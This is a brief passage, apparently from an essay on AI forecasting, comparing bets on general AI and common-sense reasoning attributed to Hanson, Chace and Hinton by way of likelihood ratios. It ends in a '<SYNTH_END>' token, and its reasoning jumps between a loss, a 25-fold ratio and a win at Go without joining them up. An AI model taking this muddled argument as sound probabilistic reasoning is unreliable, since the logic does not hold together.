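A loss would not refute Hanson's estimate for general AI, because Chace himself said that common sense falls far short of general AI. But a loss would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. Someone who gave Hinton's prediction a 50% chance would have considered it 25 times as likely to come true as someone who gave it 2% did. That likelihood ratio is much larger than anyone could reasonably claim for a win at Go.
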